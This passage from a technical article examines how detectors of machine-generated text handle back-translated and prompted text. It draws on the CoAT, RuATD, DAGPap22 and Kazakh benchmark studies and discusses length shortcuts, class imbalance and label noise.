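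Machine translations are also more predictable and more literal than human ones. In *Automatic Machine Translation Detection Using a Surrogate Multilingual Translation Model*, García-Romero, Esplà-Gomis and Sánchez-Martínez (2026) found that machine translations have lower perplexity per word, meaning that a translation model assigns their words higher probabilities. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) compared translations from English into 54 languages and found machine translations significantly more literal than professional ones.

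These artefacts shrink as translators improve. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) summarises earlier findings that Transformers keep more variety than older systems and that large language models vary their wording more than dedicated translators, though their output is still statistically distinguishable from human writing. Recent language models have also closed much of the gap in literalness. A detector that learned to look for overused common words from Google's 2019 output would find less of that pattern in a translation made today.

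### Pivot languages and extra trips

The pivot language affects how easily a detector can recognize round-trip translation. In the 2021 experiments, a BERT that read only the text was 85.2% accurate on reviews that Google had translated through Russian and 86.8% on those through Japanese, but 77.7% on those through German. On Fairseq's translations, accuracy was also higher for Russian (80.4%) than for German (72.9%). German is much closer to English than Russian or Japanese is, so translating through it probably requires less restructuring of each sentence.

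A more distant pivot language can also damage the content. One review in the 2019 paper compares a film to a photo of yourself that you didn't know someone was taking. After translation into Japanese and back, the comparison was gone and the remaining sentence made little sense. A detector trained on such examples could learn to use shortness and incoherence as shortcuts.

The Parliament sentence stopped changing after two round trips, so further trips through the same software would only have produced copies. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase or back-translate their own output up to 50 times. With greedy decoding, a sentence usually settled within a few steps into a fixed form or a short cycle. One model, asked to rephrase a sentence about a prologue, kept alternating between "begin" and "start". With sampling,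 the models kept producing new sentences for much longer. Whole paragraphs rarely repeated word for word within 50 steps, although single sentences often did.

The 2019 test is weaker when the translator is a chatbot. Google's translator gives nearly the same output each time for the same input, but a language model that samples its words can change its translation on the next trip. That change makes a detector that relies on BLEU more likely to classify the text as human. Long chains can also distort the text. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) studied translation through several languages and back to the first, and found that repeated generation distorts the information in a text.

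### Detecting machine translation in 2026

Later experiments use harder material. They compare machine translations with human translations of the same source, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising translated prose.

Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, fine-tuned two multilingual encoders, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, on 60,000 human sentences from European Union documents and 60,000 translations by four open models. They tested the encoders on EU documents, medical text and conversation, including translations by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not in the training data. The table gives balanced accuracy on English text, which is the average of two shares: human translations labelled correctly and machine translations labelled correctly. Guessing scores 0.50. Each passage joins neighbouring sentences, up to 300 tokens in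 total.

| Test text | mDeBERTa, sentences | mDeBERTa, passages | XLM-R, sentences | XLM-R, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU documents | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Medical | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Conversation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

Detection barely works on single sentences from a new field. The mDeBERTa detector flagged about 69% of the medical machine translations, but its balanced accuracy implies that it also flagged roughly 65% of the human ones. Longer passages help in every case but one. Translations by new systems are also harder to detect. On EU passages, mDeBERTa caught 94% of the translations by the four familiar systems and 85% of those by the three new ones.

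Chatbots were poor at detecting machine translations in these tests. Without examples, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 14% to 30% of the English machine translations. With a few examples, they flagged around 45% of the worst translations across all the languages tested and about 16% of the best. The sentence-level encoders detected good and bad machine translations at about the same rate.

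García-Romero and colleagues gave their classifier two additional inputs, the source sentence and the internal states of a translation model that had processed both texts. It was usually 60% to 80% accurate on sentences from the systems it had trained on. The accuracy of a detector trained on Google's Russian–English translations fell from 74.4% to 61.4% on DeepL's. The researchers also tried LLMixtic, which won a 2024 competition on detecting machine-generated text. They reproduced its winning result on the competition data, but when they trained it on translations, its accuracy was between 49% and 57%. They suggest that the competition texts and the translations may differ too much or that LLMixtic needed more training data.

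People do no better, even with plenty of text. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had 15 keen readers compare excerpts of about 8,000 words from published English translations of 15 recent novels with versions by a pipeline of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The readers identified a version's origin correctly 34 times out of 60 after reading one version, and 17 times out of 30 after reading both. Some guessed wrong because they relied on em-dashes or believed that AI avoids swearing. In side-by-side comparisons of short passages, readers preferred the human version 522 times out of 772 and marked more than twice as much poor wording in the machine version. But when asked which version was the machine's, they nearly always named the one they liked less.

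Current detectors therefore need several sentences and some familiarity with the translator to identify a text whose only machine trait is translation. Back-translation should be a little easier to spot than the translations in these tests, since the human class consists of original prose and the back-translated text has been through the software twice. The KDDI results point that way, with 83.4% for back-translation and 75.0% for a single translation, though on different sentences. If an honest author writes in one language and publishes a machine translation in another, the translation is probably no easier to detect than those in the 2026 tests.

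### Which label does a back-translated text deserve?

It may not even be right to call such a text machine-written. *Triospect* (2026), a framework for detection, separates what a text contains from how the text expresses it. Either part can come from a person or a machine, which gives four cases:

| | Human wording | Machine wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Human content** | Ordinary human writing | Back-translated human text |
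| **Machine content** | AI text that a person has reworded | Ordinary AI text |

*Triospect* counts AI text as AI-generated even after a person has reworded it, so machine content is enough for the machine label. If content always decided the label, back-translated human text would be labeled human. But people building training datasets usually label it machine-generated because a machine produced the wording. A builder who does this and also wants to catch reworded AI text applies two different labeling rules in one dataset.

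The better labelling rule depends on what the detector is for. García-Romero and colleagues want to keep machine translations out of the training data for new translation systems, because too many of them make those systems worse. For that purpose, the machine label is right whoever wrote the original. A journal checking for invented research has little reason to penalize authors for translating their own papers, but a detector that learned to flag translated wording would flag those papers. If a student back-translates someone else's essay to hide the copying, the content still comes from a person, and neither label identifies the plagiarism.

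Ozaman put such text in a separate "gray zone" in the Kazakh benchmark, with machine translations of Russian web pages from before 2022, and called flagging it a policy decision. Four detectors, with thresholds set to flag about 1% of human passages, flagged between 0.3% and 17.0% of these translations. One of them, Ozaman's fine-tuned mDeBERTa, caught 98.8% of the text written directly by the generators used in its training, but only 7.9% of the translations. Trained only on human and chatbot writing, it classified most of the translations as human.

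Datasets treat back-translated text differently. CoAT, a Russian corpus, counts it as machine-written, while the organisers of the 2022 competition on generated scientific papers rejected it. Another option is to measure content and wording separately. *Decoupling Content and Expression* (2025) does this by making one version of a text that restates its content in plain language and another that keeps its style without the content. A detector of this kind could report that a text has human content and machine wording, instead of having to label the whole text as one or the other.

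The human class has the same problem in reverse, because old web pages can contain unlabelled machine translations. Ozaman checked 52 passages from the Kazakh benchmark's human class, all from before ChatGPT, and judged that five read like machine translation. If they are, a detector trained on such pages learns to classify translated wording as human, and back-translated examples labelled as machine text would teach it the opposite.

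## CoAT, a Russian corpus containing both kinds of text

The experiments described so far tested back-translation and prompted generation on different datasets, in texts of different lengths, so their scores don't show which kind of text is easier to detect. CoAT, the Corpus of Artificial Texts (Shamardina, Saidov and colleagues, 2024), contains both. Half of its 246,000 Russian texts are human-written and half come from 13 generators, which carried out six tasks: back-translation, prompted generation, ordinary translation, paraphrasing, simplification and summarisation.

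CoAT grew out of RuATD, a 2022 competition on detecting machine-written Russian that used 215,000 texts. *Findings of the The RuATD Shared Task 2022 on Artificial Text Detection* (Shamardina, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best of 30 entries labelled 83.0% of the test texts correctly, compared with 66.7% for paid human annotators.

### Making the texts

The human texts come from the Russian National Corpus (a collection that includes pre-Soviet texts), news sites, Wikipedia, social media, twentieth-century diaries and planning documents from the economics ministry. Two translation datasets supply more sentences. The generators took human texts as input. The two classes are equal in size within every task and domain.

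This balance avoids the common fault of taking human and machine texts from different sources. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, assembled 1,882 Russian documents with this fault, and a baseline given only each document's source reached a median AUROC of 1.0. A detector trained on such a collection could learn to classify documents by source rather than by how they are written.

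For back-translation, Shamardina and colleagues used three open translation models with English, French and Spanish as pivot languages. OPUS-MT has a separate model for each language pair, while M-BART50 and M2M-100 each handle many languages in a single model. According to the RuATD report, the translations were decoded with beam search, keeping the five most probable partial translations at each step and outputting the most probable complete one. Beam search favours common wording, much as greedy decoding does.

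For prompted generation, the CoAT team gave the opening of a human text to ruGPT3, a Russian model that the bank Sber released in small, medium and large versions. Sber's download pages label these models as based on GPT-2, despite the name. Each continuation could run to 500 tokens, a change from RuATD that turned out to matter. RuATD had used nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 and set the limit for each domain at the length that 90% of the texts stayed under.

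### Cleaning the output

Shamardina and colleagues first discarded duplicates, empty outputs and outputs that copied the input. They deleted special tokens, the markers a model uses to open, close or pad a text, and threw out texts containing obscene words. They kept a translation only if a language-identification model was more than 90% confident that it was Russian. Finally, they set a length range for each task: 5 to 25 tokens for translation, back-translation and paraphrasing, 10 to 30 for simplification, 15 to 60 for summarisation and 85 to 400 for prompted generation. These limits shrank the corpus by about 30%.

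The filter for copied inputs is especially useful for back-translation because it prevents label noise from short sentences that return unchanged. But it removes only exact copies. It also makes the remaining examples a little more altered than back-translated text usually is, because it drops the unchanged sentences.

The cleaning left many artefacts in the other kinds of text. Shamardina and colleagues picked out errors in the training set, including a sentence that repeats "What are you doing here" to the end, a report that breaks off before its object, and a French surname that turns into random letters. One Russian sentence opens with "There is evidence" in English. The language check applied only to translations, and it would probably have let most of that sentence through anyway.

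Shamardina and colleagues also wrote that the length limits removed length as a way to tell the classes apart. This is nearly true for back-translation, where human texts average 13.0 words and machine texts 13.3, but false for prompted generation. There, human texts average 64.8 words and machine texts 90.3, which is 39% more. They explain that the models tend to write up to the 500-token maximum. The range of 85 to 400 tokens also leaves room for human texts to cluster near the bottom while machine texts spread upwards. In RuATD, where the limit followed the lengths in each domain, the averages were 106 and 112 words.

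Cleaning can create artefacts too. Kirichenko removed the emphasis markers from one text without altering its wording, and this changed which lines the software counted as headings. Every model to which the test applied then switched from confidently classifying the text as machine-written to classifying it as human-written. In the Kazakh benchmark, Ozaman replaced email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders to protect privacy, and now only human texts contain those placeholders.

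### Which kind is easier to detect

Shamardina and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained encoders on the whole corpus. The best, a Russian version of RoBERTa, was 87.6% accurate, compared with 73.3% for a logistic regression on runs of one to three words. The improvement over RuATD's 83.0% may be largely due to the mix of texts. Counting the human counterparts, prompted generation rose from 17% of RuATD to 37% of CoAT, while back-translation fell from 17% to 7%.

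They then trained and tested a separate detector for each task:

| Task | Permitted length (tokens) | Average length (tokens) | Training texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 5–25 | 15 | 9,800 | 0.621 |
| Back-translation | 5–25 | 16 | 12,400 | 0.821 |
| Paraphrasing | 5–25 | 16 | 31,800 | 0.845 |
| Simplification | 10–30 | 21 | 28,000 | 0.768 or above |
| Summarisation | 15–60 | 31 | 26,600 | above the middle group |
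| Prompted generation | 85–400 | 99 | 63,000 | up to 0.99 |

The middle group is back-translation, paraphrasing and simplification, all at 0.768 or above. Shamardina and colleagues suggest that accuracy depends on how tightly the input constrains the output. A translation or paraphrasing model has to stay close to a given sentence, so it is unlikely to produce implausible or repetitive text. A model that continues an opening is more prone to these faults, and a detector with enough examples learns to recognize them.

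This is plausible, but text length is a simpler explanation that also fits the table. Average length rises from 15 tokens to 99, and longer texts give a detector more evidence. When Shamardina and colleagues divided the whole test set into five groups by length, the encoders' macro-averaged F1 rose from about 0.75 on the shortest texts to between 0.95 and 0.99 on the longest.

Back-translated text might be almost as easy to detect as prompted text if it were as long, even with no more evidence per token than it has now. If every token contributes a small, independent piece of evidence, the total evidence grows in proportion to the number of tokens, *n*, and the random noise in proportion to √*n*, so the detector's margin grows as √*n*. An accuracy of 82.1% corresponds to a margin of 0.92 standard deviations. Going from 16 tokens to 99 multiplies the margin by about 2.5, to 2.27, which corresponds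 to 98.8% accuracy. This is a rough estimate, and the true gain would be smaller because real words are not independent. But in the KDDI experiments, accuracy on back-translated reviews also rose with length.

The RuATD results have the same problem. The best entries were over 95% accurate on texts longer than 23 words, which make up about a quarter of that dataset. Prompted generation and summarisation together supply a quarter of the texts, and the length limits keep nearly all the translated and paraphrased sentences below 24 words, so the long texts must be mostly generated and summarised ones.

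Length can't explain all the differences in accuracy, however. Translation, back-translation and paraphrasing have the same length limits and nearly the same average length, yet their accuracies run from 0.621 to 0.845. Shamardina and colleagues' explanation, that the input constrains the output, doesn't account for this spread either, because it applies to all three. Back-translated text was also easier to detect than a single translation in the KDDI experiments, and the second pass through the translation software may explain the difference here too. Another likely cause is that the human texts in CoAT's translation task are reference sentences from translation datasets, and some are probably translations themselves. Paraphrasing had two and a half times as many training texts as back-translation, which may account for its slightly higher accuracy.

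Kirichenko points out the further difficulty that the generator changes with the task, because translation models made the back-translations and ruGPT3 made the continuations. The corpus offers a partial way around this, since all three sizes of ruGPT3 also produced simplifications, and the large one produced paraphrases. Comparing those with ruGPT3's continuations, all cut to about 20 tokens, would show how much difference the task makes when the generator and length stay the same.

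In Kirichenko's own experiment, the same model wrote on the same subject twice, with differently worded instructions. After the instructions changed, the texts scored as less machine-like on three of four measures and more machine-like on the fourth, a language model acting as judge.

### Larger models and unfamiliar subjects

Shamardina and colleagues next trained detectors on human text plus the output of one size of ruGPT3 and tested them on all three sizes. All the encoders stayed above 90%. The output of larger models was harder to detect, and detectors trained on it generalized better across sizes. OpenAI found the same with GPT-2, but Pu and colleagues, who compared thirteen generators, found the opposite.

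Length may also have played a part here. In the sample that Shamardina and colleagues analysed for style, texts by the large ruGPT3 averaged 401 characters, while those by the small and medium versions averaged 640 and 617. Some of that gap arises because the large model also wrote short paraphrases. If its continuations were shorter too, that alone would make them harder to detect. In another test, where the detector had to identify the generator, the scores for the small and large versions differed by only 0.01, so model size does not have an obvious effect on the text.

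Changing the type of text hurt detection much more. Detectors scored up to 90% on the domain they had trained on. Those trained on news or Wikipedia transferred best, but those trained on planning documents, diaries or social media could score near chance on every other domain.

The mix of tasks partly explains this. Only 12% of the diary texts belong to the prompted-generation task, against 38% to 47% in the other five domains, so a detector trained on diaries gets few long continuations in training but many in testing. But detectors trained on the planning documents transferred just as badly, even though 38% of those texts are prompted. The documents' bureaucratic style is probably too narrow to prepare a detector for other writing. Neither back-translation nor prompted generation can give training text a wider variety of subjects than the human source texts have.

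### Newer Russian datasets

RuATD's machine-generated texts soon became outdated. *M4* (2023), a multilingual dataset, reuses RuATD's human texts but pairs them with new text from more recent multilingual models. Two datasets from 2025 include Russian text from more recent chatbots, and they treat length very differently.

Batura, Bruches and colleagues (2025), in *AINL-Eval 2025 Shared Task*, collected 52,305 abstracts of scientific papers. Five models, including GPT-4-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3, generated the machine-written ones from titles and keywords. The organisers prompted the models not to open with "In this article", then removed leftover prefixes and used rules to reword other stock openings. Entrants had to identify each abstract as written by a person or by a particular model, and the final test added two new subjects and a new generator. The best entry scored 91.2% in development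 and 86.4% in the final test.

A logistic regression on weighted word counts scored 81.1% in the final test, so simple cues distinguish much of the human text from the generated text in this dataset. Length is an obvious cue, since human abstracts averaged 126.4 words and the models' averages ranged from 49.6 to 85.7 tokens. Batura and colleagues also found that people used about ten times as many digits as the models.

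The length gap in these abstracts is the reverse of CoAT's. A detector that learned from CoAT's prompted text that long texts come from machines would be wrong about these abstracts, and one trained on the abstracts would make the opposite mistake on CoAT. Combining the datasets might cancel the length shortcut or merely confuse the detector, depending on the proportions.

Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the problem while building *LLMTrace*, a collection of 589,086 English and Russian texts. The machine text comes from 38 generators, ranging from old ruGPT models to Gemini 2.5 and o3. They sampled human texts evenly across length bands and told the models how long to write. They also removed duplicates, refusals, incomplete or repetitive texts, formatting symbols and texts under five words.

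A detector built on the language model Mistral-7B and trained on the Russian texts caught 97.8% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 95.0% of those under 100 words and 99.4% of those between 100 and 400 words, but only 87.2% of short social media posts. Short texts are therefore harder to classify, even when the corpus builders have tried to balance length across the classes.

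That detector also caught 94.7% of the ruGPT texts, making ruGPT one of the five hardest generators for it to detect, even though its training data included ruGPT output. It caught at least 99.7% of the texts from early Gemma and Qwen models. Most of the other generators were newer chat models, and a detector trained mainly on their polished prose may be more likely to misclassify an older model's less regular text as human. If so, output from small models and output from new ones aren't simply interchangeable.

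### Length as a shortcut in Kazakh

Telling a model how long to write may not be enough to match the length of human text. Ozaman asked for about 150, 200 or 250 words, around the human median, but every generator fell short, with median outputs between 53% and 88% of the requested length. This left the machine texts shorter than the human ones, which is partly why Ozaman's detector flagged so many short human passages as machine-written.

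Ozaman trained another detector with added output from two Kazakh-built models, KazLLM and Sherkala, because the original detector often missed their writing. At a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, detection rose from 47.1% to 76.5% for KazLLM and from 62.7% to 80.0% for Sherkala. But 64.4% of Sherkala's outputs were shorter than 120 words, and the added text strengthened the detector's association of short texts with machine writing. At the default threshold, the new detector flagged 82.2% of the 50-word human excerpts, up from 24.4%.

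The detector can tell the classes apart without relying on length. When Ozaman tested the original detector only on passages of 120 to 220 words, its AUROC was still 0.998. Short human texts receive scores that are too high for the default threshold.

Two remedies reduced false flags on short human text. Ozaman cut half of the human training passages to lengths typical of the machine text, and 15% of both classes to between 40 and 120 words. In a version of the detector that also trained on altered alphabets, the shorter passages lowered the share of 50-word human excerpts flagged at the default threshold from 26.9% to 13.2%. Most of the improvement came from setting a separate threshold for each length range, using human passages kept out of training. With both remedies, the detector flagged 1.3% of the short human excerpts and caught 67.3% of the short machine ones. With the separate thresholds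 alone, it flagged 1.5% and caught 79.4%.

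## DAGPap22: a test of adding back-translated and GPT-2 text

Ozaman chose extra training text from the two generators that the Kazakh detector was missing, but builders who use a free translator or GPT-2 rarely have such a close match. The 2022 competition DAGPap22 (Detecting Automatically Generated Scientific Papers) asked entrants to label short scientific excerpts as human-written or machine-written. Glazkova and Glazkov, one of the 14 teams, tried adding back-translated and GPT-2 text to the training data, and all twelve of their attempts lowered the score.

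### Where the excerpts came from

The competition grew out of problems with papers in the Elsevier journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. In 2021, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov reported that the journal's papers contained "tortured phrases", odd substitutes for standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence" and "colossal information" for "big data". One likely source is paraphrasing software that replaces words with synonyms without regard to context. One of the competition's organisers, writing as yorko in *How I helped organize the COLING track*, recalls that Elsevier staff and the three researchers examined 50 papers containing suspicious phrases and flagged most of them. Elsevier also found traces of plagiarism in most of the journal's retracted papers.

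Kashnitsky, Herrmannova and colleagues (2022), in *Overview of the DagPap22 Shared Task on Detecting Automatically Generated Scientific Papers*, describe nine sources of text. Two are human: excerpts from older issues of the journal, and abstracts of papers related to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which range from poverty to clean energy. The other seven carry the label "fake". One consists of excerpts from the journal's retracted papers. The organisers made the remaining six by running software on human abstracts:

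- A summarisation model condensed abstracts from each of the two human collections, which gave two sources.
- GPT-Neo 125M continued the first sentence of abstracts from each collection, which gave two more.
- Spinbot, an online paraphrasing tool, reworded the development-goal abstracts.
- GPT-3 wrote text from the first sentence of an abstract, after a few examples in its prompt.

GPT-Neo 125M is a small open model from the research group EleutherAI, with almost exactly as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2. The competition's training data therefore contained text that a model of this size had generated from prompts before any entrant added more.

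About 69% of the texts were "fake". The organisers pooled the nine sources and split them at random into 5,327 training texts and 21,310 test texts, with the same mix in each. They deliberately kept the training set small. (Glazkova and Glazkov count slightly more training texts, 1,686 human and 3,664 machine-written, or 5,350.) Excerpts were about 500 characters long, according to the competition's later website, DAGPap.

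Some "fake" labels are less certain than others. The organisers generated the summaries and continuations with software themselves, but they infer that software produced the retracted papers from the retractions and the state of the text. A retracted paper may contain paragraphs that a person wrote or copied from someone else.

### What word counts could catch

The organisers supplied two baselines. A logistic regression on weighted word counts, much like OpenAI's simple classifier for GPT-2 text, reached an F1 of 82%. A fine-tuned SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, reached 98.3%. Eleven teams beat the logistic regression and five beat SciBERT.

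Kashnitsky and colleagues then broke down the simple classifier's accuracy by source:

| Source | Label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of development-goal abstracts | Machine | 100% |
| Summaries of journal abstracts | Machine | 99.9% |
| Development-goal abstracts reworded by Spinbot | Machine | 98.9% |
| Excerpts from retracted journal papers | Machine | 97.0% |
| GPT-3 text | Machine | 95.5% |
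| GPT-Neo continuations of journal abstracts | Machine | 87.3% |
| GPT-Neo continuations of development-goal abstracts | Machine | 74.0% |
| Original development-goal abstracts | Human | 57.4% |
| Excerpts from older journal papers | Human | 57.3% |

The summaries are easy to detect because the summarisation model opens most of them with "This paper is focused on..." or "In this paper, the authors...". People rarely call themselves "the authors" in their own abstracts, so the first few words are enough to identify most of the summaries. Spinbot's tortured phrases are nearly as good a cue because they rarely appear in other text. A detector could score close to 100% on these three sources without learning to detect text from any other summariser or paraphraser.

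The 97% score on retracted papers surprised the organisers. Tortured phrases probably explain some of it. The subject matter may explain more, because the human excerpts came from earlier issues of the same journal, and topics in computer engineering change quickly. A classifier that counts words would detect a change in topics as readily as signs of machine writing.

GPT-3 was easier to catch than GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters, even though GPT-3 was by far the strongest generator in the set. GPT-Neo's weakness may have made its text harder to detect. Glazkova and Glazkov's paper includes examples of outputs that repeat their prompt, a common failing of small models. The prompt is a human-written sentence, so repeating it adds human vocabulary, which can make the text look quite human to a classifier that counts words and ignores their order. SciBERT takes word order into account,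 so a sentence appearing twice in 500 characters would be one of the easiest signs for it to learn. This difference may account for some of the 16-point gap between the two baselines.

The simple classifier did worst on human text, wrongly flagging about 43% of it, or 13 of every 100 test texts, given that 31 in 100 were human. Kashnitsky and colleagues suspect that the imbalance between the classes is the cause, and the arithmetic supports this. If the words of an excerpt are equally likely in human and machine text, the classifier has only the proportions of the training data to go on, and these give a probability of 3,664 ÷ 5,350, or 68%, that a machine wrote it. The classifier therefore calls an excerpt human only if its words are at least 2.2 times as likely in human text. Many ordinary excerpts don't meet that standard, especially when most of the machine-written texts are reworked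 human abstracts on the same subjects.

Oversampling removes this handicap by making the evidence-free probability 50%.

### Back-translation, tried and dropped

The organisers also considered a tenth source, excerpts back-translated through German and similar languages, but left it out after finding that the results looked "almost identical to the originals". They attributed the similarity to how good translation systems had become, which fits the KDDI Research finding that back-translation changes little in text already close to the wording the software tends to produce.

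The organisers made this judgement by eye and don't report training a detector on the discarded texts. Detectors did far better than people on back-translated text in the KDDI experiments, so the discarded excerpts probably contained patterns that a detector could find.

Their decision is still defensible, because it is unclear how such text should be labelled. Kashnitsky and colleagues mention translation from an author's native language as a possibly benign use. They suggested that a longer chain, such as English to Swahili to Korean to English, might leave clearer artefacts and make the text "look more fake", but did not try it. A detector trained on the output of such a chain would learn to recognise bad translations, which few cheats would submit.

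The organisers included no back-translated text in the test set, so entrants who added it to their training data would not score higher just because their detectors learned to recognise it.

### The experiment by Glazkova and Glazkov

Glazkova and Glazkov fine-tuned three encoders, SciBERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. For each they first measured the score with random oversampling of the human excerpts and no added text. They then added 1,000 new texts to the training data, varying two things:

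- the method, which was back-translation by Google Translate or continuation by GPT-2;
- the source of the original texts, which was either the competition's own training data or KP20K, a large collection of abstracts of computer-science papers.

Combining three encoders, two methods and two sources gives twelve runs with added text, and each has a matching run that uses the same encoder with oversampling alone. Every run was scored by 3-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into three parts, trains on two and tests on the third, and repeats until each part has been the test set once. Every labelled excerpt therefore counts in the score.

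All twelve runs scored lower than oversampling alone. The last column below gives a rough estimate of the size of the losses, treating a point of F1 as if it were a point of accuracy on the 5,350 excerpts.

| Added text | Runs | Runs below oversampling alone | Average loss (F1 points) | Roughly, in excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | 6 | 6 | 0.28 | 15 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 6 | 0.84 | 45 |
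| GPT-2, leaving out the worst run | 5 | 5 | 0.59 | 32 |
| All twelve | 12 | 12 | 0.56 | 30 |

The worst run, DeBERTa with GPT-2 continuations of KP20K abstracts, lost 2.09 points, or about 112 excerpts. Even without that run, GPT-2 text lowered scores by about twice as much as back-translated text. Glazkova and Glazkov therefore entered the competition with an ensemble of the three encoders trained with oversampling alone, which scored 99.24% on the test set.

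Adding 1,000 machine-written texts worsened the class imbalance. The competition data had only 1,686 human excerpts, and the additions raised the machine-written total from 3,664 to 4,664. To balance the classes, oversampling then had to repeat each human excerpt 2.8 times on average, up from 2.2. The detector therefore got more copies of the same human excerpts and more machine text of a kind that the test didn't contain. Adding new human text would help correct the imbalance, and human-written scientific abstracts are free.

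KP20K may have led the detector to treat computer science as a sign of machine writing. Its abstracts are all about computer science, and if Glazkova and Glazkov added only machine versions of them, then most computer-science abstracts in the training data were machine-written. Human excerpts from a journal about microprocessors would be the most likely to be misclassified as a result. The worst run fits this explanation, though one run is weak evidence. Adding the original KP20K abstracts to the human class alongside their machine versions would have prevented this problem and eased the shortage of human text.

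GPT-2's larger effect is harder to explain. Its continuations go off topic and stop at a length limit, so they differ more from the competition's texts than back-translations do and may pull a detector further from what it needs to learn. But the training data already contained continuations by GPT-Neo, so one might have expected similar text to help. Perhaps the encoders had already learned everything useful from the GPT-Neo text.

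### How much the twelve runs prove

All twelve runs lost to their counterparts, but the runs aren't independent, because the four runs for each encoder share a single comparison score. If that score happened to be lucky, all four would lose together. The chance of twelve losses is therefore higher than the 1 in 4,096 it would be if the runs were independent and each were as likely to win as to lose.

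A fairer calculation treats the five runs for each encoder as a group. If the added text made no difference and the scores varied only by chance, the run without added text would score highest one time in five. The probability of this happening with all three encoders is 1 in 125. This still points to a real loss, but the calculation assumes that chance variation is independent across encoders, and all three probably trained on the same thirds of the data.

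Glazkova and Glazkov report no measure of variance, so a reader can't tell how much the scores would change if they repeated a run with a different random seed. The test set does allow a rough estimate of the noise from the choice of excerpts. A detector that is 98.5% accurate makes about 80 errors on 5,350 excerpts, and chance in the choice of excerpts moves that number by about 9 either way. The difference between two such detectors would vary by about 13, so the average loss from back-translation, 15 excerpts, is about as large as the noise in a single comparison. The real noise is probably somewhat smaller because the paired runs were tested on the same excerpts, but the randomness of training adds some back. The loss from GPT-2, 112 excerpts, is far too large to blame on the choice of excerpts, though fine-tuning occasionally goes badly for reasons unrelated to the data.

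The detector was also already more than 98% accurate, so added text could improve its accuracy by less than two percentage points but could reduce it by much more. The result could have been the opposite on a harder task where the detector started at, say, 75%.

The experiment's most important limitation is that it did not test the detectors on an unseen generator. Both cross-validation and the competition's test set used the same nine sources that the detectors had trained on. Text from other generators is usually added to prepare a detector for unfamiliar ones, and that benefit would not have appeared in these scores. The experiment shows only that the added text did not improve detection of familiar generators and probably made it slightly worse.

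Glazkova and Glazkov back-translated text with *BackTranslation*, a Python library on PyPI that picks one of two pivot languages if the user doesn't name one. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to specify the pivot language, since some pivots leave clearer artefacts than others.

### A competition that was too easy

The winning team, whose *SynSciPass* dataset also contains translated and GPT-2 text, found that detectors trained on the DAGPap22 data did badly on text from other sources. The organisers agreed, writing that detectors could not support Elsevier's production systems and that any new model for which there was no training data, such as the then-unreleased GPT-4, would probably defeat a detector. They later wrote on their website that the detectors failed on unfamiliar subject areas as well as on new kinds of model.

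The organisers redesigned the task. In *Overview of the DagPap24 Shared Task on Detecting Automatically Generated Scientific Papers* (Chamezopoulos, Herrmannova and colleagues, 2024), they attribute the scores above 99% partly to generators that left fixed patterns, such as the summariser's stock openings. For the new version, they used 30,000 full articles and altered about a quarter of each. One method replaced roughly 75% of the eligible words with random synonyms, another summarised the passage with a small model called T5, and the third had ChatGPT paraphrase it. Entrants had to label every word, so a detector had to find where the altered passages began and ended.

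Adding back-translated and GPT-2 text made little difference among the top systems. The organisers' SciBERT baseline scored 87%, but the best four of 28 teams scored above 99%. One team finished sixth with 89.83%, then fixed a tokenisation bug and reached 99.46%. The bug had lowered its score by nearly ten points, about 17 times the average drop in Glazkova and Glazkov's twelve runs, which is a reason not to read much into differences of a few tenths of a point between systems.

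Chamezopoulos and colleagues concluded that representative training text is hard to make. Another reading is that the test texts in both years came from the same few methods as the training texts, and a large encoder will nearly always learn to recognise those. The plan on the website for a 2023 edition was to keep some generators and subjects out of the training set, which would have been a more useful test.

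### What a misleading label does to a detector

Back-translation can also harm a detector through label noise, and the size of this effect can be calculated. Suppose some of the added texts are labelled as machine-written but are near-copies of human writing that no feature of the text can separate from it. The detector has to give the same probability *p* to all texts of that kind, whatever their labels.

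Say the training data contains *M* machine-labelled and *H* human-labelled texts that look alike in this way. The total penalty on them, using the formula for fine-tuning given earlier, is

−*M* log *p* − *H* log(1 − *p*)

The penalty is smallest where its slope is zero, which is where *M*/*p* = *H*/(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives

*p* = *M* / (*M* + *H*)

So the detector learns a probability equal to the share of texts that look like this one that are labelled as machine-written. A better encoder only gets closer to that share.

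Now put in the competition's numbers. Before any text is added there are 1,686 human and 3,664 machine-written excerpts. Add 1,000 near-copies of human text, labelled machine, and the machine class grows to 4,664. Oversampling then repeats the human excerpts until there are 4,664 of those too. If the near-copies resemble the human excerpts in general, and the original machine-written excerpts don't, then

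*p* = 1,000 / (1,000 + 4,664) ≈ 0.18

Every ordinary human text now gets a probability of about 18% of being machine-written, where a detector with clean labels would have given it something close to zero. (In 3-fold cross-validation the detector trains on only two thirds of the excerpts. If all 1,000 added texts go into each round, the figure rises to about 23%.)

At a threshold of 0.5, the near-copies in the training data do no harm to a clearly human text, since its score of 0.18 is well below the threshold. They do serious harm at a strict threshold. A journal might have an editor look at any submission scoring above 0.1, because it would rather waste an editor's time than publish a fabricated paper. With clean labels the editor would see a few of the human papers, but with the near-copies in the training data the editor would see all of them.

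Texts in the grey area do suffer a little even at 0.5. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) gives the general formula for two classes. If *e*₁ is the chance that a human text carries the machine label and *e*₀ the chance that a machine text carries the human one, a detector trained on the noisy labels learns

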